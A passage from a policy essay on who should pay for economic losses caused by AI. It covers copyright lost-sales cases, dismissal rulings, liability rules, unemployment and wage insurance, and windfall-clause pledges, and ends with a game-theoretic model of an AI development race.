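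BP soon complained in court that it was paying for losses unrelated to the oil spill. Judge Carl Barbier ruled that a business that met the formula, and swore on the claim form that the spill had caused its loss, did not have to prove anything more. A federal appeals court upheld him in 2014 by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. BP won a separate ruling that claimants' accounts must match revenue with the costs of earning it. BP first expected the settlement to cost $7.8 billion, but its later estimates were well above that.

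The courts were holding BP to a bargain, and the formula was tolerable because the spill had a date and a map. AI has neither. A V in the accounts is also the mark of a temporary shock. Applied to AI, the test would pay a shop that recovered from a recession and reject a translation agency that lost its clients for good. (The settlement had another route for businesses that did not recover, but they had to explain what else had held them back.)

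### Lost sales in the copyright cases

Claims about competition from AI have gone furthest in copyright law, because developers copy books, songs and pictures to train their models, and copying without permission is normally unlawful. Developers answer that the copying is fair use, a defence in American law. Judges weigh four factors in deciding whether it applies, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. They therefore consider lost sales when deciding whether the copying was unlawful, before anyone calculates damages.

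Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books (*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways in which this might have cost them money. He rejected the idea that people could read the books through Llama, because neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than about 50 words of any book. He also refused to count the licence fees Meta would have paid, because anyone who copies without permission has avoided a fee for that use, and counting it would make the copyright owner win every time.

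His third category was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce huge numbers of new ones that copy nobody's text but take sales from human novelists or bury their books in online shops. Chhabria thought this would often defeat a fair-use defence, though less often for famous authors, whose readers want a book by that person. Meta argued that such competition was legitimate. Chhabria answered that Llama competed better because Meta had copied the authors' creative work.

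The authors still lost, because they had hardly mentioned dilution and had no evidence of it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales of their books in the period after Llama 3 came out. The authors had a report that mentioned AI-written books "flooding Amazon", but it did not establish that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with the thirteen authors' own, or how many sales they took. The authors also did not compare their prospects with what they would have been if Meta could not copy their books. Chhabria admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes dilution as a harm that could count but that the authors had not properly pleaded.

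Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world where developers train models without copyrighted books, and those models could still write. A novelist's sales might fall from 10,000 copies to 6,000. Perhaps 1,000 of the lost readers have given up novels for television, and 1,500 would have bought AI novels even if developers had used only books that are out of copyright. The copying then accounts for the other 1,500, well under half of the loss. Sales records don't show how many readers would have bought AI novels anyway, so somebody would have to estimate how well a model that nobody has built would write.

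Copyright owners have one advantage over other claimants, because the fourth fair use factor considers what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did. An author should therefore not have to show whose model wrote each competing novel. Market shares served the same purpose in *Sindell*. Chhabria nonetheless wanted evidence that Llama in particular could write competing books.

Another judge in the same district had rejected the dilution argument two days earlier. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared training a model with teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing authors. He held that training on books was fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go on towards trial (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*, 2025). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and no author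 had to prove a lost sale. American copyright owners who registered their works in time can ask for damages within limits set by statute, up to $150,000 a work if the infringement was wilful. Congress allowed this because lost sales are hard to prove, a difficulty that also affects claims over AI.

The legal publisher Thomson Reuters, the claimant with the best evidence of lost customers, won before the trial judge in 2025. It had sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used thousands of summaries of court rulings from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train an AI search engine. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that the judge counted the effect on a *potential* market for AI training data as enough. That reasoning is close to the licensing argument that Chhabria rejected four months later. On appeal, according to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters said it had lost that licensing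 market and the exclusive use of its own material, and also faced direct competition.

Ross had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross aspired to compete directly and used the summaries for a highly similar purpose. The court called it an ordinary copyright case. Ross's product only returned passages from existing rulings and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected other claimants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. In April, the same court had sided with a copier in a dispute over building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the codes' owner had failed to prove that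 the copier had taken over its market.

Music publishers have found such proof harder to produce. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused their request to stop Anthropic from training its Claude models on their lyrics, which they said was damaging their licensing business. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* quotes her finding that their statements lacked specifics. She also declined to define a licensing market before anyone had decided whether AI companies needed licences, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. A year later Anthropic found helpful evidence in a call where Universal Music, one of the claimants, had told investors there was "no indication" that dilution of royalties by AI was material to its revenue, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Universal had reason to reassure investors, but it would have difficulty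 arguing the opposite in court.

Judge Lee heard Anthropic's fair-use defence on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a later hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. She cannot say which lost sales to count until she knows which kinds of output are in dispute.

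Dilution is also central to the combined lawsuits of newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Outsiders have filed 56 briefs there, and at least 44 of them discuss dilution, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, likewise argues that the author of the *Bridgerton* novels has no right to keep competing romances off the market. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same objection in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that licensing markets for AI training already exist and that harm to those markets counts.

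Chhabria's answer to the objection is the stronger one where the copying caused the lost sales, because a rival who uses an author's own work to compete with that author is doing more than offering a better alternative. It does not help authors who would have lost the same sales to a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. They are in the same position as the Gloucester schoolmasters, who had no claim for the income they lost to a rival school.

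### Dismissals in China

Employment law can make a company liable for conduct that competition law permits. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker with notice if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Some employers have argued that AI is such a change. Arbitrators in Beijing rejected this argument in a case published in December 2025, about a worker who collected map data. They reasoned that the company had chosen to automate and could not treat its own choice as an outside event.

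A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in the case of a worker whose employer had automated the job, as the technology writer Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Китайский суд запретил увольнять сотрудника только потому, что его работу автоматизировал ИИ*. The company had offered the worker another post at much lower pay. The usual severance is a month's pay for each year of service, and a worker who wins such a case can get twice that, or twelve months' pay after six years.

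The courts in these cases did not have to separate AI from other causes, because the employers had named AI as the reason. That made the rule easy to apply, but another employer can avoid it by blaming falling orders, often with some truth. Pak (2026) notes in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that China's leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI while the economy is sluggish. The statute also has a separate procedure for mass layoffs, and "major technological innovation" is one of the permitted grounds, so a support centre that followed this procedure could lawfully dismiss 50 people for a reason that would not justify dismissing one.

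Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *Una sentencia china no exportable sobre despido e inteligencia artificial*, argues that the Chinese ruling does not carry over to other legal systems. Spanish law, for instance, lists technical change as a ground for dismissal and sets a fixed severance for it. An American worker dismissed at will would have no basis to sue.

### What the European Union's new rules cover

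The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It also makes causation easier to prove. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces, the court presumes the link. The court may also presume a link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

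These rules are generous to claimants when several causes are at work, but they cover a narrow set of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property and data that people use only for work. If an AI heating controller bursts a family's pipes, the manufacturer pays. If an AI agent wipes a company's customer records, the company must rely on its contract. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability under the directive, so the illustrator and the support-centre staff cannot claim. They would have no claim even if it did, because the software that displaced them was not defective.

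The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault, but abandoned it in 2025. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on the law of each member state.

### Developer or deployer

A claim can be brought against a developer, which makes an AI system, or a deployer, which puts it to use. Liability usually depends on who broke a rule. Copyright claims over training are brought against developers because they did the copying. Workers bring dismissal claims against deployers because only the employer owes them anything. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The passenger had lost only money, but had relied on the airline's advice, and such reliance is one of the exceptions to the rule on pure economic loss. The tribunal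 rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Developers can face liability when they take over part of the deployer's decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Tenants have likewise sued landlords and the seller of the landlords' rent-setting software. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model has a better defence when an employer cuts jobs, because the employer made that decision itself.

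The principle that whoever profits should pay does not clearly favour suing developers either. The support centre's software saved customers $2 million and cost 50 workers a total of $1 million. If the developer charged $300,000 for it, compensating the workers in full would take more than three times its revenue from the sale. The centre passed its savings on to customers, so it has little to pay compensation with. Most of the gain went to a million customers, who received $2 each and whom the workers cannot sue.

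In principle, the choice of which company to sue matters less than it seems, because a developer that expects to pay damages will raise its price, and a deployer that expects to pay them will ask for a discount or an indemnity. In practice, developers' standard terms often cap what they owe, and small deployers cannot negotiate those terms. A deployer may also be bankrupt by the time its former staff sue. If it ran a free model on its own computers, there may be no developer that earned revenue from that use to sue instead.

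## The case for helping people whatever cost them their job

An AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and a lawsuit against an AI company both require establishing what caused a loss. Many researchers who study job loss would pay aid to workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

Suppose two people lose their jobs at the support centre on the same day, one because software has taken over their calls and the other because demand fell and the company closed their team. Both have rent to pay. In the United States both may also lose their health insurance, because many workers get it through their employer. The economist Edwards (2026) calls this arrangement "cruelly punitive" for the unemployed, since anyone who wants to stay on a former employer's plan has to pay the employer's share as well as their own. That cost doesn't depend on whether software or falling demand ended the job.

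AI's victims are also harder to identify than trade's were, because almost any employer can use AI, whereas imports compete with particular products. The people AI harms could include staff at firms that refused to use it and lost their clients, café workers near a closed office, and the 30 support-centre workers whose jobs disappeared only because two causes coincided. Leibenluft concludes that, because AI is likely to change work across so many industries, most of the help designed for its victims should in practice go to everyone who loses a job.

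Leibenluft also argues that it is unfair to base support on why someone lost their job. Suppose AI replaces an analyst earning $140,000, and a Florida warehouse that has lost orders dismisses a packer earning $30,000. An AI-only programme as generous as Trade Adjustment Assistance could support the analyst through two years of retraining, while the packer's unemployment benefits would run out after 12 weeks. Leibenluft calls it perverse to do much more for a well-paid worker because of what ended the job.

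Predicting whom AI will hurt is also difficult. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to people who did not need it. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," the article argues. The think tank Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) accepts that the pace and size of the job losses are uncertain but says this does not excuse inaction. Aid regardless of cause suits that position, because Congress can enact it before anyone knows how many jobs AI will destroy.

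The claim that both workers have the same needs is weaker. If demand recovers, the specialist can do the same job at another centre, but the call handler may find that every centre has bought the software. Leibenluft acknowledges that job losses from trade harmed some people and places more than other job losses did, because they were so concentrated. But the relevant fact here is whether an occupation is shrinking, and officials can find that out without deciding why a particular worker lost their job.

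Leibenluft's plan follows this logic. Everyone who loses a job would get much better support than now, and people facing unusual harm from a new kind of shock would get extra help. Officials could presume that workers in certain high-risk occupations qualify for the extra help, with little paperwork. Leibenluft accepts that some people unaffected by AI would receive it, because the administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers. In 1973, Richard Nixon proposed a simpler plan to phase out the trade programme and pay more generous unemployment benefits to all.

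### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance already comes close to ignoring what caused a job loss. Officials check that a worker has earned enough over roughly the past year, is looking for work, and lost the job through no fault of their own. The fault rule excludes most people who quit or were fired for misconduct. To apply it, officials must know how the job ended, which the employer can usually report on a form, but they don't have to find out why the employer needed fewer people.

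The programme's weaknesses are in its take-up, duration and payment levels. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that almost three quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified in 2022 did not apply, many because the rules confused them or the application was too complicated. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. A federal scheme can add 13 to 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

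Policy researchers have proposed a national floor that would replace 50% to 75% of wages. A higher floor would still miss people whom AI harms without ending a job. A graduate who can't get hired because software now does the junior work has no earnings record to claim on. A self-employed illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures typically has no cover. Removing the need to prove cause helps neither of them, since the rules still require the loss of a job with an employer.

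Equitable Growth would repair unemployment insurance but considers it insufficient, because the program was designed to carry people through temporary slumps, not a lasting change in the kinds of work available. Edwards suggests letting people choose a public job, such as work on the census, instead of benefits.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that certified unions and worker centres run their own funds alongside the states' funds. Workers could choose to have their payroll contributions sent to a union-run fund, which would provide benefits, retraining and help in finding a job if they were laid off. Nobody would have to prove that AI caused the layoff. Funding would come from employers, workers and federal subsidies. The hope is that a displaced call handler would get advice from an organisation that knows the trade, and that unions would gain members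 whom they could help to bargain over new software.

### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, even if the new job pays far less. Wage insurance then makes up part of the difference for a limited time. The United States has tried it as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the compulsory training and instead receive up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. The programme capped the total at $10,000. It also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 (Marketplace, *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption*, 2024).

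A 52-year-old who earned $42,000 at the support centre and finds a job at $34,000 loses $8,000 a year. The scheme would pay half of that loss, or $8,000 over two years. An analyst whose salary falls from $90,000 to $49,000 would be due $20,500 a year and would reach the cap in just under six months. If the new job paid $51,000, the analyst would get nothing. These limits keep the money away from the well paid, which answers Leibenluft's complaint about perversity, but they also make the scheme a poor fit for professionals who lose their jobs to AI.

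The effect of wage insurance is hard to measure because only people who took a pay cut received payments, and they probably differ from people who did not. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, therefore compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs, and so old enough to qualify, with workers who were just under. They linked trade petitions to census records for 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. Disability insurance rules also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work and could hide part of the benefit of wage insurance. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance, and subtracted that difference from their estimate.

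Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the advantage had disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, excluding the payments, than workers who were just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from going back to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people had settled for worse jobs, but the scheme didn't move them into growing industries either, which its supporters had hoped it would. It saved the government money, because the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments.

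These are strong results from a careful design, but they describe people of about 50 whom trade had displaced, and the comparison group could still get retraining and extended benefits. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, an earlier study of Virginia, that wage insurance and the trade programme's training might do about equally well in the long run. The researchers also warn in *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, that employers might offer lower pay if most job applicants had wage insurance. A scheme that paid for itself among trade-displaced workers might therefore not do so nationally.

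Foreign trials did less well. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost pay if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The effects were modest. In Germany, people had to apply before starting a new job, and few took part.

An office can calculate wage insurance from two payslips, without knowing why the worker lost the old job, which is why economists proposed extending it long before generative AI. Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005), in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, wanted to protect people against "structural shifts of whatever form". The Hamilton Project's *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance* would replace ordinary unemployment benefits with payments to people who take lower-paid work and personal accounts that they could draw on while unemployed. It estimated that this could cut the share of laid-off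 workers who suffer very large pay cuts from 14% to 7%. In autumn 2026 Litan published new details and costs of a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

Other researchers would still make help depend on what caused the job loss. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" for a brief rise in unemployment, which would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee, because wage insurance pays only people who have found work and so would help little.

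### Europe's change of rule

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which the EU started in 2007, helps national governments pay for retraining, career advice and job-search support after large layoffs. At first a government had to show that changes in world trade had led to at least 1,000 redundancies. After the financial crisis destroyed jobs for reasons that had little to do with trade, the EU added the crisis as a permitted cause in 2009, for a limited period, and lowered the threshold to 500. The addition lapsed at the end of 2011, and the EU restored it from 2014. Workers with the same needs could therefore gain or lose eligibility when the list of causes changed.

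Regulation 2021/691 dropped the list. According to its preamble, trade, technology and the move to a low-carbon economy affect one another so much that it is increasingly difficult to single out one cause of a job loss. A government now has to show a major restructuring, which normally means at least 200 redundancies, either within four months at one company, counting its suppliers and downstream producers, or within six months among companies in the same industry and region. The support centre's 80 layoffs would be too few on their own. If three centres in one region each cut 80 jobs within six months, their government could apply for aid for all 240 workers, whatever mix of software and weak demand caused the cuts.

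The fund has since helped people who would have been hard to classify under the old rules. When FedEx reorganised the Liège hub of TNT, a parcel company it had bought, the fund contributed about €2 million for some 560 workers, or roughly €3,500 each. But applications stayed rare, and in 2024 the EU cut the fund's yearly ceiling from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices. The test of cause is gone, but governments still have to apply, pay up to 40% of the cost and wait for approval from the European Parliament and the Council. In 2025 the European Commission proposed helping workers at restructuring companies before they lose their jobs.

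### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Extending Florida's benefits from 12 weeks to 26, at the state's maximum of $275 a week, would cost up to $3,850 more for each person still out of work. The cost of wage insurance is easier to contain because only people who have taken a pay cut receive it. If a million people a year each drew the full $10,000, it would cost $10 billion a year, or about $60 for every American with a job, before any savings on other benefits. An AI-only scheme would cost less, but much of the saving would come from turning away people in the same difficulty.

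Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that past programmes did little for the people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance partly support them. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that the programme had cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned over four years. Benjamin Hyman later followed workers for ten years, comparing those whose petitions happened to reach lenient investigators with those whose petitions reached strict ones. Retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings during training and earned $50,000 more over the decade. Hyman's study is better designed, and Mathematica's covered only four years, several of them in a deep recession, which is a short time to judge training.

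Solon and Gramm also fear that safety nets could leave millions idle. Equitable Growth cites research finding that unemployment benefits in California had little effect on people's willingness to work between 2000 and 2020. *Resilient by Design* also describes such effects as generally limited. The concern applies least to wage insurance, which pays people only once they are working.

Supporters of displaced workers object for a different reason. They think the 50 support-centre workers whom AI displaced are each owed the full $20,000 they lost, whereas a general programme treats them as people in need and may pay them far less. Voters seem to recognise the distinction. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, job losses to foreign competition reduced support for the governing party more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials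 had denied more workers trade aid. Leibenluft's extra payment would preserve part of this special claim. It would also bring back the problem of deciding who qualifies, though a worker wrongly refused would lose only the supplement.

Finally, giving aid regardless of cause does not by itself make anyone who gains from AI pay for it. States fund unemployment insurance through payroll taxes and raise the rate for firms whose former staff claim more, but firms pay the tax only on the staff they still have. In Florida the top rate is 5.4% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. A support centre there that kept 20 of its 100 staff would owe at most $7,560 a year, while maximum benefits for the other 80 would come to $264,000. It would owe no payroll tax on any software that replaced them. The union-run funds would depend on payroll contributions too. But the programme could help people regardless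 of cause and still raise money from those who gain from AI. Leibenluft suggests that taxes on those who profit most from AI could help to fund it.

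## The case for company pledges to share extreme profits

A windfall clause would raise money from AI companies by contract instead of by tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the proposal and defines a windfall roughly as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

A company that will probably never earn extreme profits gives up little by pledging early to share them. The pledge may also earn it goodwill, help it recruit researchers and reduce the risk that a government will seize its assets. Offers made after the profits arrive can fail. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made a fortune from Congolese uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the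 profits.

### What a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's annual profit before income tax, measured as a share of world output. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output this year at just over $128 trillion. The table applies the illustrative brackets to that figure.

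| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate | Owed on a $200 billion profit | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $0.72 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $0 | $144 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% | $0 | $0 |
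| **Total** | | | **$0.72 billion** | **$155.5 billion** |

The smaller payment is 0.36% of the company's profit and the larger is 7.8%. Most of the difference comes from profit above 1% of world output. A company earning exactly $1.28 trillion would owe $11.5 billion, or 0.9% of its profit, close to the share a typical large American company already donates. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Apple, which earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, would have owed roughly $150 million.

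The early payments are deliberately small so that everyone can practise while little money is at stake. A company that had been paying for years would also find it hard to argue in court that it had never meant to be bound. Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, earning more always leaves the company with more.

The amount owed depends heavily on how world output is measured. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* gives about $126 trillion at market exchange rates but $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Under the purchasing power measure, the company earning $200 billion would owe nothing and the one earning $2 trillion would owe about $18 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using estimates from a body such as the World Bank, which publishes both measures, so the contract would have to specify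 which measure to use.

### Who would receive the money

The company would pay a separate body, the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds. A panel of experts could fund whatever projects did most for human welfare. A trust could hold the money for everyone alive in equal shares. Or an oversight board could finance teams that use AI for goals governments already agree on, such as ending hunger. They leave the choice open, but they want a distributor that is effective and accountable, that the public sees as legitimate, and that the companies will accept.

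None of these bodies would need proof that AI had harmed anybody. A company earning $2 trillion would owe $155.5 billion whether its software had displaced ten million people or none. The distributor could help call handlers from the support centre without asking whether software or weak demand had caused their layoffs. A trust that paid everyone equally would give each of them about $19 that year, against a loss of $20,000. The same money could pay $20,000 each to nearly 7.8 million displaced workers, but reserving it for them would again require proof of cause.

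Harm can also occur when no company owes anything under its pledge. If 20 AI companies earned $100 billion each, none would have to pay, even though their combined profit would be $2 trillion. Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers, as happened with the support centre's software, and leave no windfall to share. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They wrote the clause for the unlikely case in which a few companies capture most of the gains, and they want different policies for other cases.

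### Which profits count

Under the clause, someone must still decide which profits belong to the company and, perhaps, which of them come from AI. Suppose a company earns $1.5 trillion, much of it from an advertising business that existed before AI began choosing the advertisements. To charge only the profit due to AI, an accountant would have to estimate what the business would have earned without it, which is as hard as dividing the support centre's 80 lost jobs. The illustrative schedule avoids this by counting all of a signatory's profits. As a result, a company could owe money on phones or advertising that it would have sold without AI.

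Even if a pledge counts all of a company's profits, the company could lower its payments by changing when it earns them. A company that made $2 trillion in one year and nothing in the next would owe $155.5 billion. If it spread the same profit evenly over both years, it would owe $17.4 billion in total. It could also hold profits down by spending heavily on new buildings. O’Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's stock-market value instead, which managers cannot push down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

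Moving profit to a subsidiary is easier to prevent. Multinationals cut their taxes this way because governments tax companies country by country, but the contract could cover the parent company and count the worldwide profits of every subsidiary and affiliate. A company also could not avoid the pledge by paying the money to shareholders first, since it must account for its debts before it pays dividends.

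The clause is harder to apply to profits that go to a supplier. If an AI developer buys its chips from a company with no real competitors, the chip maker can raise prices until it takes most of the profit. The clause does not cover that money unless the two companies are affiliates or the chip maker has also signed. A developer can also reduce its payment by charging customers less. That would be a loophole if the same people owned the developer and its customers, but otherwise it spreads the gains, which is the clause's purpose. In the 20% bracket, each $100 that a company gives up in lower prices reduces its payment by $20, so it costs the company $80 before tax.

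The developer might instead sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least what the technology was worth to the seller. This argument works for technology that is already earning a windfall, but less well earlier, when the technology's value is uncertain. A developer that sold promising software for $120 billion, and had no other profit that year, would owe nothing, and the buyer would keep any later windfall.

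### Why company law might allow it

Directors owe duties to their shareholders, who may object to giving away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, courts there seldom overrule directors who have no personal interest in a decision. The courts also allow gifts of a reasonable size, and they judge what is reasonable by looking to the federal tax deduction for company donations, which is limited to 10% of taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, payments would exceed 10% of profit once a company earned more than about $2.4 trillion.

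O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. They compare the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would be absurd pay for running a small start-up, but the options were worth far less when the company granted them.

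They also estimate the cost for a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year, they value the promise at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a commitment that a company makes once.

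That estimate assumes that a windfall is unlikely and years away. If a company in 2026 had a one-in-ten chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 2031 onwards, the cost of signing, calculated by the usual method, would be about $106 billion. Directors could still point to goodwill, but they could not call the cost trivial. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer, and the legal argument for signing would also weaken as that happened.

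Supporters of these pledges expect them to be enforceable once a company has signed. American courts enforce charitable pledges even when the charity gives nothing in return, and shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge the decision. A Delaware court would also be reluctant to cancel the rights of the body distributing the money if it had done nothing wrong. But supporters admit that a company earning a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten the people who enforce the contract.

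English law looks less favorable. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student, points out that an English court can refuse damages for losses it considers too speculative, and a judge might see the profits of an AI that does not yet exist that way. The court would not undo a sale of the developer's technology to an innocent buyer, nor would it order anyone to carry out a promise for which the other side gave nothing. A developer might therefore find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it. The post recommends having the distributor give something in return, letting a panel of experts value the loss, and promising shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique. The problem is worst when a company breaks the contract early, because the debt can be calculated once the profits appear in its accounts.

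### A model of companies racing to build powerful AI

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether companies would want to sign a windfall clause, a pledge to share extreme profits, and whether signing would make them more careful. They added the clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

In that model, each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, if a rival's win is as good for the firm as its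 own, to 1, if a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the follower can overtake it only by going below 0.2. Winning that way is worth just under 0.2, while losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower does not try. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

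Now suppose both firms have promised to donate half the prize if they win. They place the donations on the same scale of enmity, say at 0.3, because they like the causes better than a rival's profits but not as much as their own. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. The follower has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.68. The chance of disaster falls to 32%, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 although it gives half the prize away. In general, the winner's safety is

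$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda e}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is the lead, *e* the enmity between firms, *τ* the share pledged and *d* the enmity towards the donations.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can gain by leaving the promise to the others. In their main example, two firms decide before they know their capabilities, which range from 0 to 2, and each firm's enmity towards a rival's victory is 0.5. Without a clause, disaster follows 23% of the time and each firm has an expected payoff of 0.58. If they pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, and each gets 1 minus its enmity towards the donations. Signing is therefore worthwhile if that enmity is below about 0.42. With five firms, their formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and a limit of about 0.67, so the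 firms would sign even if they liked the donations somewhat less than a rival's victory. Firms gain more from the pledge when the race is more dangerous.

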